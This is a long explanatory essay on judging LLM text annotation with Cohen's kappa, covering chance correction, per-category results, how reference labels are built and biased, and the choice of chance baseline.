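# Measuring the reliability of LLM annotation with Cohen's kappa: chance correction, results by category, and the choice of baseline

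## What is checked when an LLM labels text

Annotation means assigning a category from a fixed list to each item in a collection, such as each message in a chat log or each sentence in a speech. Social scientists and companies annotate text to count things in it, such as how many customers complain or how often politicians mention taxes. People used to do most of this work. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) instead, because a model can label hundreds of thousands of messages, too many for a research team to read.

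The usual way to check an LLM's labels is to compare them with reference labels on a sample of the items and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. The reference labels most often come from people. Kappa allows for the matches two annotators would produce by chance.

Human and machine annotators both work from a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and examples. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) wrote one with 28 categories, which they call codes, for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbot use. One code covers messages in which the chatbot restates what the user has just said, but excludes summaries that the user asked for and messages that only repeat a single word. Most of the work of writing a codebook goes into exclusions like these,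 because they settle cases on which two careful readers would otherwise disagree. The team had an LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes to all 391,562 messages in the logs, and compared 560 of its judgements with their own.

Moore and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question for each code, so one message could carry several codes or none. In the simpler design, every item gets exactly one category. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used an LLM to sort ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use. One author labelled 194 of the conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched on 88% of these, and kappa was 0.82. These figures are close, but for some other data they are very far apart. A table of counts is the easiest way to see why.

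### The agreement table

Take an invented example. A shop has 1,000 chat messages from customers, and its codebook has a category "complaint". A person has read every message and supplied the reference labels; an LLM has labelled the same messages. An agreement table counts, for each pair of categories, how often the reference gave one and the LLM the other. With all the other categories merged into "not a complaint", it has two rows and two columns:

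| | LLM: complaint | LLM: not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: complaint | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reference: not a complaint | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two annotators give the same label, here (30 + 930) / 1,000, or 96%. Prevalence is the share of items that belong to a category. Complaints have a prevalence of 50 / 1,000, or 5%, according to the reference labels.

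The LLM labelled 50 messages as complaints, the same number as the reference, so a manager who wanted only the number of complaints could use either set of labels. But only 30 messages are labelled as complaints in both. Someone who used the LLM's labels to find complaints to read or reply to would open 20 messages that are not complaints in the reference and miss 20 that are.

The LLM's raw agreement of 96% is a much weaker result than it looks. A rule that labels every message "not a complaint" without reading it would match the reference on all 950 messages that are not complaints and fail on the other 50, for a raw agreement of 95%. The LLM finds 30 of the 50 complaints and the rule finds none, but their raw agreement differs by only one percentage point. When 95% of items lack a feature, almost all of the raw agreement comes from items on which it is easy to agree.

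The useless rule can even come out ahead. For half of their check, Moore and colleagues drew ten messages at random for each of the 28 codes, 280 in all, and had three people judge whether the code applied. The majority said yes for 25 messages. The LLM found 19 of these, missed 6, and applied the code to 30 messages where the majority had not; on the remaining 225 both said no. Raw agreement comes to 244 / 280, or 87.1%. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 255 / 280, or 91.1%. Judged by raw agreement alone, the team should have switched the model off, which is plainly the wrong conclusion about an annotator that finds three quarters of what it is looking for. (The table does show a real weakness, though a different one: people confirmed only 19 of the 49 messages that the LLM picked out.)

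Raw agreement can also overstate reliability among human annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, and its three authors independently labelled 100 texts per study. Their average pairwise agreement was 88% on a task about fiscal policy and 90% on one about commercial issues. But Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators, was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.37 for commercial issues. The commercial task was one of four in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and in all four raw agreement exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. With only 100 texts, one changed label can move alpha a good deal in such cases, so the second decimal means little, but the gap in alpha between the two tasks is far too wide for this to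 explain.

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

Researchers who call an LLM a reliable annotator may be referring to its consistency, agreement, or correctness. Consistency means that the model gives the same label when it labels an item again. Agreement means that its labels match the reference labels. Correctness means that its labels are right under the codebook.

Older work on human coders makes similar distinctions. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff separated stability (the same coder labels the text again), reproducibility (independent coders label the same text) and accuracy. According to the textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity*, he considers stability the weakest form of reliability and accuracy the strongest. Another textbook chapter, *Reliability in unobtrusive research*, defines accuracy as correspondence to a pre-existing standard. Labels that are accurate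 in this sense are correct only if the standard is correct. For most LLM annotation, the standard is a set of labels that someone made under time pressure, so matching it shows only that the LLM agrees with those labels.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure, since it needs no reference labels. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, gave 14 LLMs from seven developers the same 1,350 financial news articles and asked whether each article would have a positive or a negative effect on the company's share price the next day. Every model labelled every article five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero. They give the share of articles with five identical answers as 90–98% in the abstract, but the detailed results show 88–98% for most models, and 86% and 76% for two DeepSeek models.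 Part of the shortfall comes from answers such as "neutral", which the prompt did not allow and the team counted against the model.

For agreement, the team used labels from StockNewsAPI, a commercial news service. They had picked equal numbers of positive and negative articles, so a rule that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and the trouble with rare categories does not arise. The models matched the service's labels on 76–88% of articles. Consistency turned out to be a poor guide to which models did best, as five of the 14 show:

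| Model | Five identical answers | Match with the service's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 98.4% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.2% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 93.6% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 83% |

The large Gemma model was the most consistent across repeated runs, but it matched the outside labels less often than the much smaller Gemma model. The DeepSeek model changed its answer or gave an invalid one on about one article in seven, yet it matched the outside labels slightly better than the large Gemma model.

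The table doesn't show whether the small Gemma model labels financial news best, because StockNewsAPI produces its labels by looking for keywords in titles and subtitles. If a headline announces a narrower loss than expected, a keyword rule may label it negative because it contains "loss", although investors would probably welcome the news. A model that relies on single words would agree with the rule, while a model that understood the sentence would score lower. This is only a guess at why the small model leads, and Megahed and colleagues did not test it, but they do call the labels an imperfect ground truth. They also compared the models' answers with share price movements on the next trading day, relative to the S&P 500 index. Every model's accuracy was within about three percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The same set of answers can therefore be almost perfectly consistent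 and agree fairly well with a keyword rule, yet be useless as a forecast. They add that next-day prices reflect much besides the news, so even a correct label may fail to predict them.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also vary between runs. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that 6% of GPT-5.4-mini's labels for stereotyping changed when it judged the same 200 texts twice at temperature zero. The changes clustered among longer texts near the cut-off between the two labels.

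If a model labels an item "positive" on one run and "negative" on the next, at least one of the labels must differ from the reference, so low consistency between runs is evidence of error. High consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLMs score 300 texts from 0 to 100, three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the texts. Its scores averaged 23 points above those of nine human raters and correlated with them at only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The human raters correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, so vagueness in the task is unlikely to explain the model's low correlation with them.

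Comparing labels from several LLMs is a better test than rerunning one, but different LLMs can also agree on wrong labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLMs rated texts about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, yet the highest correlation between any LLM's ranking and the human ranking was only 0.33. Models that have learned from similar data may well share errors. On one simpler question in the same study, all three LLMs matched the human labels 96–98% of the time, so results on one question are a poor guide to results on another.

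Agreement also depends on whose labels serve as the reference. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid per task over the internet). The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A report that gives only "agreement with humans", without identifying the raters, could therefore mean either result.

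Correctness is the hardest of the three to establish. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when an LLM and a human label differ, the LLM may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow more than one reasonable answer. An agreement table puts all these cases in the same off-diagonal cells. Moore and colleagues reviewed some of the disagreements in their own study and found examples of each. In one message, a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. The LLM applied the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, but two of the three human annotators did not. On rereading, the team thought the LLM had probably been right, but the message still counts against it in their published figures. When the LLM and the reference make the same error, the table counts it as a match and the error goes undetected.

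### Where kappa fits in

In this kind of check, kappa measures the LLM's agreement with the reference labels. It corrects for chance agreement, so the rule that never finds a complaint scores zero instead of 95%. It doesn't measure whether the LLM would give the same labels if it were run again. If the reference labels are wrong, a high kappa means that the LLM has reproduced their errors.

An overall kappa can also hide a category that the model cannot label. Across their full sample of 560 messages, Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.57 between the LLM and the human majority, but the values for individual codes range from 0.00 to 0.90. Agreement was highest on the code for users who express isolation, which the LLM applied to ten messages, nine of them confirmed by people. Agreement was barely above chance, at 0.03, on the code for a chatbot expressing friendship with the user. The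 LLM applied that code to six messages, of which people confirmed one, and missed two others that people had marked. Each code's kappa rests on only 20 messages, so a new sample could change it considerably. Still, the same LLM went on to apply the friendship code to 21,580 chatbot messages in the full logs, and a reader who had seen only the overall kappa would have had no reason to doubt that count more than any other.

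## Building the reference labels

In the shop example, one person read all 1,000 messages and supplied the reference labels. This takes the least work, but nobody can tell how closely a second careful reader would have agreed with those labels. A better procedure is to draw a sample, have at least two people label it independently, and record how well they agree before settling their disagreements. A mistake at any of these steps can change the LLM's kappa, sometimes by 0.2 or more, even though the LLM's labels stay the same.

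### Drawing the sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the texts the LLM will label, excluding any used to write the codebook or adjust the prompt. Random samples contain few examples of rare categories, so researchers often add texts likely to belong to them. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, a study of emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation assessed its newer open-source projects. On a test set of 120 emails with extra positive cases, GPT-4o did well on all six codes. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. The team then had it label 3,149 emails and, for each code, re-read 60 emails to which it had assigned that code. Between 8% and 53% of these labels were wrong, depending on the code.

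Part of the drop occurred because the corpus has a larger share of negative emails, which gives the model more chances to mark one by mistake. But the development emails also included few in which people argued about a criterion without using it to judge a project, and such emails were common in the full collection. GPT-4o applied several codes more often in the corpus than the team had expected from the reference labels, which was the warning sign.

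Dunivin and colleagues then labeled a new random sample of 150 emails. The code for mentors' involvement applied to only about six of them, too few to evaluate it, so they added the re-read emails and weighted the results back to natural rates. Without such weighting, kappas from an enriched sample are not comparable with those from a random one. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI-agent forums, gives the same caution about its own balanced subsample.

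### Labelling independently

Each coder should work from the same codebook as the LLM, without seeing labels from the LLM or other coders. Two people did this for *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a review of software engineering research, sorting the same papers by the problem each addressed. On the 88 papers with complete labels, the model's kappa was 0.64 with one coder and 0.80 with the other. A team with a single coder would have had only one of these figures to report. The gap was wider in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, where one LLM's kappa was 0.74 with one coder and 0.44 with the other, and the two coders' kappa with each other was 0.53.

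Coders often differ because some apply a category more readily than others. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items. One found 7 and another found 42, and kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. An LLM that marked 40 items would seem to overuse the category heavily compared with the first coder, but to use it about the right amount compared with the second. Counting how often each coder uses each category can reveal these differences before any comparison with the LLM.

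Whether coders should practise together first is harder to decide. Nakamura and two colleagues relabelled texts from 14 political science studies without training, pilot coding or reconciliation, because discussion would have given them shared rules that the LLMs had never seen. This makes the comparison between people and models fair, but it probably lowers agreement among the people. The low alphas on their four tasks with rare categories may therefore partly reflect inexperience as well as rarity, and they concede that a trained team would likely have agreed more.

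### Recording agreement before discussion

Once two coders have resolved every difference through discussion, their labels agree perfectly, so a kappa computed at that point is not evidence of reliability. The team needs to save the first-round labels and compute agreement from those. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, did this before a GPT-5.2-assisted review of its labels.

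A low figure at this stage usually means that the codebook needs work. For one of their 14 tasks, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and exclusions and labelled the same 100 texts again. Alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain could come from having seen the texts before. Most of the recent LLMs also agreed better with the coders under the new rules, however, and they had no memory of the first round, so the rules themselves probably helped. (Two small, older models did worse with the longer codebook.)

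*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) describes SILICON, a procedure for reducing error in LLM annotation. Coders label a batch independently, measure their agreement, discuss the differences on record, revise the guidelines and then try a fresh batch. They stop only when they reach a kappa of 0.5 on their first pass through new items, which avoids measuring agreement on texts they already know. The team presents this target as a compromise between rigour and feasibility.

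### Resolving disagreements

Adjudication turns several people's labels into one. With three or more coders, a majority vote is enough for a yes-or-no category. Two coders can discuss each difference until they agree, as the two experts did for the 120 Apache emails, or a third person can decide. Because experts' time is expensive, *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, recommends reconciling selected labels after the main round instead of reviewing all of them.

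When coders settle disagreements by discussion, the senior or more stubborn coder may win most of the arguments, and the "consensus" is then in effect one person's labels. Researchers can check for this by using the saved first-round labels to count how often each coder's original answer survived. If the same coder's answer survived in nine disputes out of ten, the discussion had this problem.

A less obvious mistake is to re-read only the items on which the LLM and the reference differ. In the shop example there were 40 of these, and kappa was 0.58. If a reviewer sides with the LLM on half of the missed complaints and half of the false alarms, the mismatches fall to 20 and kappa rises to 0.79. Even if all the reviewer's decisions are right, this procedure can only turn mismatches into matches. Nobody rechecks the 960 messages on which the LLM and the reference agreed, and both may have mislabeled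 some of them. To correct a reference fairly, the reviewer also needs a random sample of the matches, mixed in with the mismatches and with the source of each label hidden.

### How errors in the reference change kappa

Cheng and colleagues work out what an imperfect reference does to measured agreement. Take a yes-or-no category and a reference that is wrong on a share *e* of the items, equally often in both directions. Then

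observed agreement = (1 − 2*e*) × the LLM's true accuracy + *e* + *J*

where *J* stands for the extra matches that arise because the LLM and the reference tend to choose the same label, right or wrong, more often than independent annotators of their accuracy would. If *e* is 10%, the LLM is right 90% of the time and the two err independently, *J* is zero and observed agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 82%. Even a perfect LLM would reach only 90%. If instead the LLM errs on exactly the same items as the reference, agreement is 100%, although its accuracy is still 90%.

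A majority label from several coders usually contains fewer errors than one coder's labels, and this alone raises the LLM's score. Suppose half the items belong to the category, and three coders are each right 90% of the time, independently. Their majority is right on 97.2% of items. An LLM that is also right 90% of the time, independently of the coders, matches a single coder on 82% of items, for a kappa of 0.64, and the majority on 88%, for a kappa of 0.76. Real coders' errors are seldom independent, so the gain in practice is less predictable, but it can still be large. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed GPT-4's ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. For ratings of how well each message explained the reason for a change, Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4 and the median of six human ratings was 0.75. Between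 GPT-4 and each person separately, it averaged 0.65.

Reference labels also depend on who makes them. For six tasks, Cheng and colleagues built two references from the same finished guidelines. Three research assistants who had helped write the guidelines made one, and three who had played no part in writing them made the other. The first group agreed with each other better on every task. The widest reported gap was for sorting customer-service messages by intent, where the average kappa was 0.61 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. Yet on that task, every LLM's labels agreed less with the first group's than with the second's, by 0.16 to 0.23. On another task, judging whether a product description conveys a sense of connectedness, every LLM's labels agreed more with the first group's, by 0.14 to 0.22.

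Cheng and colleagues attribute the result for customer messages to shared mistakes, with the LLMs and the newcomers misunderstanding the task in the same way. That may be right, but the data fit another explanation about as well. The first group had settled hard cases in conversation and may not have written down every decision. An LLM that applied the written guidelines faithfully would then agree with the newcomers, who also had only those guidelines. Cheng and colleagues mention such unwritten rules. Without labels known to be correct, we can't tell from agreement figures which explanation is right. The practical test is to give the codebook to someone who took no part in writing it and see where that person's labels differ from the first group's.

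### Labels made with a model's help

Suppose an LLM drafts all the labels and a reviewer changes 5% of them. The finished reference agrees with the LLM on 95% of items, however accurate the LLM is, because those labels are the LLM's own. The problem is worse when people are reluctant to overrule suggestions, and two large experiments suggest that they overrule them too rarely.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and Covid vaccination, using a codebook of 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked unaided and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. The majority of unaided annotators applied only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, compared with 81–87% for annotators who saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against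 the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against those of people who had read its suggestions as text, although its output was identical in both comparisons. The suggestions also changed the substantive findings, as assisted annotators applied the label for people who base vaccine decisions on data to 19 excerpts, compared with 4 for unaided annotators.

Annotators can agree more simply because they all saw the same suggested labels, so high agreement doesn't rule out bias from the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38% when the labels appeared already highlighted. Assisted annotators took longer per excerpt, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

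The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so specialists might resist the suggestions better. Some suggestions may also have been good ones that unaided readers had overlooked. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check emissions figures, whose correct values were known, against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures and planted errors among them, but the screen attributed each figure to an AI. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the rules in the instructions. Rules of that kind make up most of a codebook. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants also flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't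 show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

It is safest to hide the model's answers from annotators until their first-round labels are final. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on classifying speakers from what they say, revealed the LLM's answers only after annotators had made their own judgements, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. This can recover real omissions, such as the hint in "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker is vegetarian, which the LLM detected. The LLM's kappa should still be computed against the labels people gave before seeing its answers, or that kappa should at least be reported beside the one based on the revised labels.

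### A blind review of human and LLM labels

These precautions improve the reference labels but don't show that they are right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. They had three trained people and five LLMs apply a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages from educators using an AI platform for schools. Messages could carry several codes and averaged about two. An education researcher who hadn't taken part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for the same message, without knowing who or what had produced them.

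The team measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that both annotators gave a message divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If one chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and the other "Grading" and "Special Education", they share one code out of three and the similarity is 0.33. The measure ignores the roughly 70 codes that neither applied, which would otherwise dominate the result. It does not correct for chance, so its values are not comparable with kappas. Average similarity was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and an LLM.

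The expert preferred the human codes and the LLM codes about equally often, although by the usual reasoning the LLMs had done much worse. Of the 555 pairs comparing a person's codes with an LLM's, 515 produced a clear preference, and the expert chose the human codes in 265 of these (51.5%). Results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its clear decisions against people and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37%, so a different selection of models would have changed the total.

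The results for single codes pull apart in the same way. When a code appeared in only one of the two sets, the team counted how often the expert preferred the set that had it:

| Code | Preferred when an LLM applied it | Preferred when a person applied it |
|---|---|---|
| ELA Skills Development (English language arts) | 61% | 30% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 65% | 23% |
| Tiered Scaffolding (support at several levels of difficulty) | 27% | 86% |
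| Generate Summative Assessments (end-of-unit tests) | 21% | 75% |

In the first row, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well on English language arts, at 0.48, but Liu and colleagues conclude that they shared too narrow a reading of the code. A majority vote would have carried that reading into the reference labels, and an LLM with the broader reading would have scored lower as a result. Part of the coders' agreement may come from their three rounds of practice together, whereas the LLMs received only the written definitions.

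These percentages are rough because half the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs, and because the expert chose between whole sets, so the result for one code also depended on the others in its set. The study also used only one expert, and Liu and colleagues accept that someone else might have sided with the coders. The study therefore shows that people can agree on labels that a qualified reader rejects, but it doesn't settle who was right about English language arts.

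### Human–human agreement as a comparison

An LLM can agree with majority labels more than people agree with each other, even when it is no more accurate than they are. Agreement between people is therefore not a ceiling on the LLM's kappa, though researchers often treat it as one. In the example where the annotators and the LLM are each right 90% of the time, two people reach a kappa of 0.64 with each other, while the LLM reaches 0.76 with the majority.

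A fair comparison gives a person the same advantage by holding out each coder in turn and scoring that coder against the pooled labels of the others. He and colleagues did this for nine comparisons in which earlier studies had tested LLMs as raters of software. In one, Mistral Large rated how readable pieces of code were. Its alpha with the median of nine human ratings was 0.28, above the 0.23 among the people themselves but below the 0.40 for held-out people. With 124 pieces of code, the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 could be due to chance, but the model no longer appeared better than the people. In all nine comparisons, the LLM scored below the held-out people. The method needs about four coders to work well, because with three, each held-out person is compared with only two others.

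Restricting the comparison to difficult items again makes the model look misleadingly reliable next to the human raters. On the code summaries where three raters all differed, GPT-4-turbo agreed with their median at 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. These items were chosen because the raters disagreed, so the human score was bound to be low. When He and colleagues replaced the model with a person and selected items on which the other raters disagreed, that person appeared to beat the others by a similar margin.

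The average agreement between two people is sometimes a very low baseline. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the same 140 speech samples from language learners. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39 on average, but a typical rater's scores correlated with the average of all 80 at about 0.6. A machine whose scores correlated with that average at 0.5 would exceed the 0.39 between pairs but still do worse than the typical rater.

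On the seven of the 14 political science tasks where people agreed better, their average alpha was 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same LLMs 0.29 to 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues found that the LLMs disagreed with a coder most on texts where the other two coders disagreed, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the codebook. Human–human agreement shows how hard a task is under the codebook as written, but it can't show that the labels are good enough to use. When the three authors tried to identify emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. An LLM could equal that by labelling at random, so matching the coders' level of agreement would be no evidence of good labels until someone rewrote the codebook.

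## Calculating kappa and what the chance correction removes

Once the reference labels are settled, kappa takes a few lines of arithmetic. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for two annotators who each assign every item to exactly one category from the same list:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is chance agreement, the share of items on which we would expect the annotators to match if each assigned labels at their own usual rates but independently of the other.

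Suppose one annotator gives a label to a share *a* of the items and the other gives it to a share *b*. If their choices are unconnected, the probability that both give it to the same item is *a* × *b*. They can match on any category, so chance agreement is the sum of these products over all *m* categories:

p_e = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ

### A worked example

Another invented example uses 1,000 chat messages from tutors to their students. The codebook has three categories: explanation, praise, and probing question (one that gets students to set out their reasoning).

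| | LLM: explanation | LLM: praise | LLM: probing question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: explanation | 540 | 20 | 40 | 600 |
| Reference: praise | 20 | 275 | 5 | 300 |
| Reference: probing question | 70 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 630 | 300 | 70 | 1,000 |

The matches on the diagonal give p_o = (540 + 275 + 25) / 1,000 = 0.840. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

- explanation: 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.378
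- praise: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090
- probing question: 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007

These add up to p_e = 0.475, so κ = (0.840 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.365 / 0.525 = 0.695.

If the LLM's 1,000 labels were shuffled and reassigned to the messages at random, an average of 475 would match the reference. The LLM's actual labels match on 840 messages, which is 365 more than that average (the numerator). Perfect agreement would be 525 more than the average (the denominator). Kappa is therefore about 0.70, meaning that the LLM achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over shuffled labels. The percentage of labels that match is higher, at 84%.

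*New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) describes the denominator as the largest value the numerator can take, which is true only if the two annotators have the same total for each category. Here the LLM used "explanation" 630 times and the reference used it 600 times, so they had to disagree on at least 30 messages. The category totals allow at most 600 + 300 + 70 = 970 matches, so kappa could not have exceeded 0.94.

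An LLM that labelled every message "explanation" would match on 600 messages, an observed agreement of 0.60. Its chance agreement would also be 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, so kappa would be zero. Kappa is negative when labels match less often than shuffled ones would. If two annotators never matched, kappa would be −p_e / (1 − p_e), which equals −1 only when p_e is one half.

For the shop's complaint labels, the same steps give a p_e of 0.905 because complaints are so rare, and this high p_e is why their kappa is only 0.58. In the tutoring table, the LLM found only 25 of the 100 probing questions, which can't be inferred from the overall kappa of 0.695.

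### Chance agreement is a model

We can count the 840 matches directly, but we have to calculate the 475 expected by chance, because no one actually shuffled the labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, explain that this calculation always requires a model of what annotators would do if only chance guided them. Cohen's model assumes that each annotator would use each label as often as they actually did, but regardless of the item.

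The word "independent" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Annotators should work independently, without seeing each other's labels. If they understand the codebook, their labels will still be strongly related, because both are responding to the same messages. p_e is the agreement expected if the labels were statistically independent, with no such relation. Cohen's formula compares the observed agreement with this hypothetical case, and doesn't require the real labels to be statistically independent.

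It is also wrong to conclude that 475 of the 840 matches were lucky. That would follow only if the annotators had labelled every message at random. Suppose instead that both recognise the right label on a share *k* of the messages and label the rest at random, at their usual rates. Raw agreement is then

p_o = k + (1 − k) × p_e

and solving for *k* gives (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), which is kappa. On this account, the annotators recognised about 695 messages and guessed on 305, and 47.5% of the guesses, or about 145, happened to match. The number of lucky matches depends on the story one tells about how people guess, and the table alone can't show which story is true.

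### Three versions of chance

Cohen's was not the first formula of this kind. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein had proposed the S coefficient in 1954 and Scott had proposed pi (π) in 1955. Both subtract chance agreement and divide by what remains, exactly as Cohen did, but they calculate chance agreement differently. For the tutoring table, the three versions give:

| Coefficient | How labels would fall by chance | Chance agreement | Value |
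|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator keeps their own rates | 0.475 | 0.695 |
| Scott's pi | Both use the average of their rates | 0.475 | 0.695 |
| S | Both use every category equally often | 0.333 | 0.760 |

S measures how much better the annotators agreed than two people choosing among the three categories at random, with equal probability. Its defenders argue that equal rates are the best assumption when nothing is known in advance about how common each category is. Artstein and Poesio reply that the labels provide an estimate of this once the work is done. They also repeat Scott's objection that a researcher can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. This objection seems to me decisive for LLM annotation. Adding seven unused categories to the tutoring codebook would lower the chance agreement used in S to one in ten and raise S to 0.82 without changing any label.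 Kappa and pi would stay the same, since an unused category adds zero to their sums for chance agreement.

Kappa and pi are much closer to each other. For each category, Cohen multiplies the two rates and Scott squares their average, which makes Scott's result larger by the square of half the gap between the rates. In the tutoring table, the rates differ by 0.03 for explanations and for probing questions, so Scott's chance term is larger by 2 × 0.015², or 0.00045. Scott's chance term is never smaller than Cohen's, so kappa is never lower than pi.

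The gap between kappa and pi grows when one annotator applies a category much more readily than the other. Suppose a strict annotator says yes to 30 of 100 messages, and a lenient one says yes to the same 30 and to 30 more. They match on 70 messages, and kappa is 0.44 while pi is 0.39. If two annotators instead each say yes to 45 messages, with 30 in common, they also match on 70, but kappa and pi are both 0.39. Some critics object that kappa is higher for the first pair because they disagree about how common the category is.

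Artstein and Poesio consider this less paradoxical than it seems. Raw agreement and chance agreement come from the same labels, so the annotators' rates can't diverge while everything else stays fixed. In their view, the choice between pi and kappa depends on whose agreement one wants to know about. Pi compares raw agreement with chance agreement between any two annotators who might have applied the codebook, which suits a test of the codebook, while kappa uses chance agreement between the two who did the work.

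Someone checking an LLM is usually interested in one particular model and one particular reference, so Cohen's version is the natural choice. But the difference in rates then has to be examined separately, particularly if the labels will be used for counting. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) recommends that any assessment of agreement begin by comparing how often each annotator uses each category. The totals in the tutoring table show that the LLM would report 70 probing questions where the reference has 100.

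### Do annotators behave as the model assumes?

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that the standard chance correction assumes annotators deliberately label at random as often as possible. In their caricature, two annotators draw coloured marbles before each item, label at random if the colours match, and look at the item only if the colours differ. Real annotators rarely label at random on purpose. They look at every item and guess only when they can't tell which label applies.

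To measure how often people guess, the team had more than 300 people compare the lengths of bars on a screen. They set the lengths so that people would mostly hesitate between the two longest bars. Someone who can't tell these two apart is right half the time, so two people who both guess will match on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. Doubling the number of matching wrong answers therefore estimates how many matches came from guessing. The team resampled 9,950 pairs of judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how unevenly the right answers fell among them.

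Lucky matches made up 13% of the judgements on average, whereas Cohen's chance term averaged 57%. Removing the lucky matches left an average agreement of 0.56, but kappa averaged only 0.24. The chance term also moved in the wrong direction. It was 63% in the easiest sessions, where people matched by luck on 2% of items, and 51% in the hardest, where they did so on 38%. This is probably because people who can see the right answers will choose some categories more often than others if the right answers are uneven, and uneven rates increase the chance term, p_e. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in observed reliability, compared with 31% for kappa. S averaged almost exactly the right value, partly because it was too high in some sessions and too low in others.

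The comparison between 13% and 57% is a little unfair to Cohen, because his term is the chance agreement expected if people guess on every item. If they guess only on items they don't recognise, lucky matches would be (1 − κ) × p_e, or about 44% with the experiment's average figures. This is still more than three times what Zhao and colleagues observed, so the objection holds. However, they ask others to replicate the experiment, and judging bars is very different from applying a codebook.

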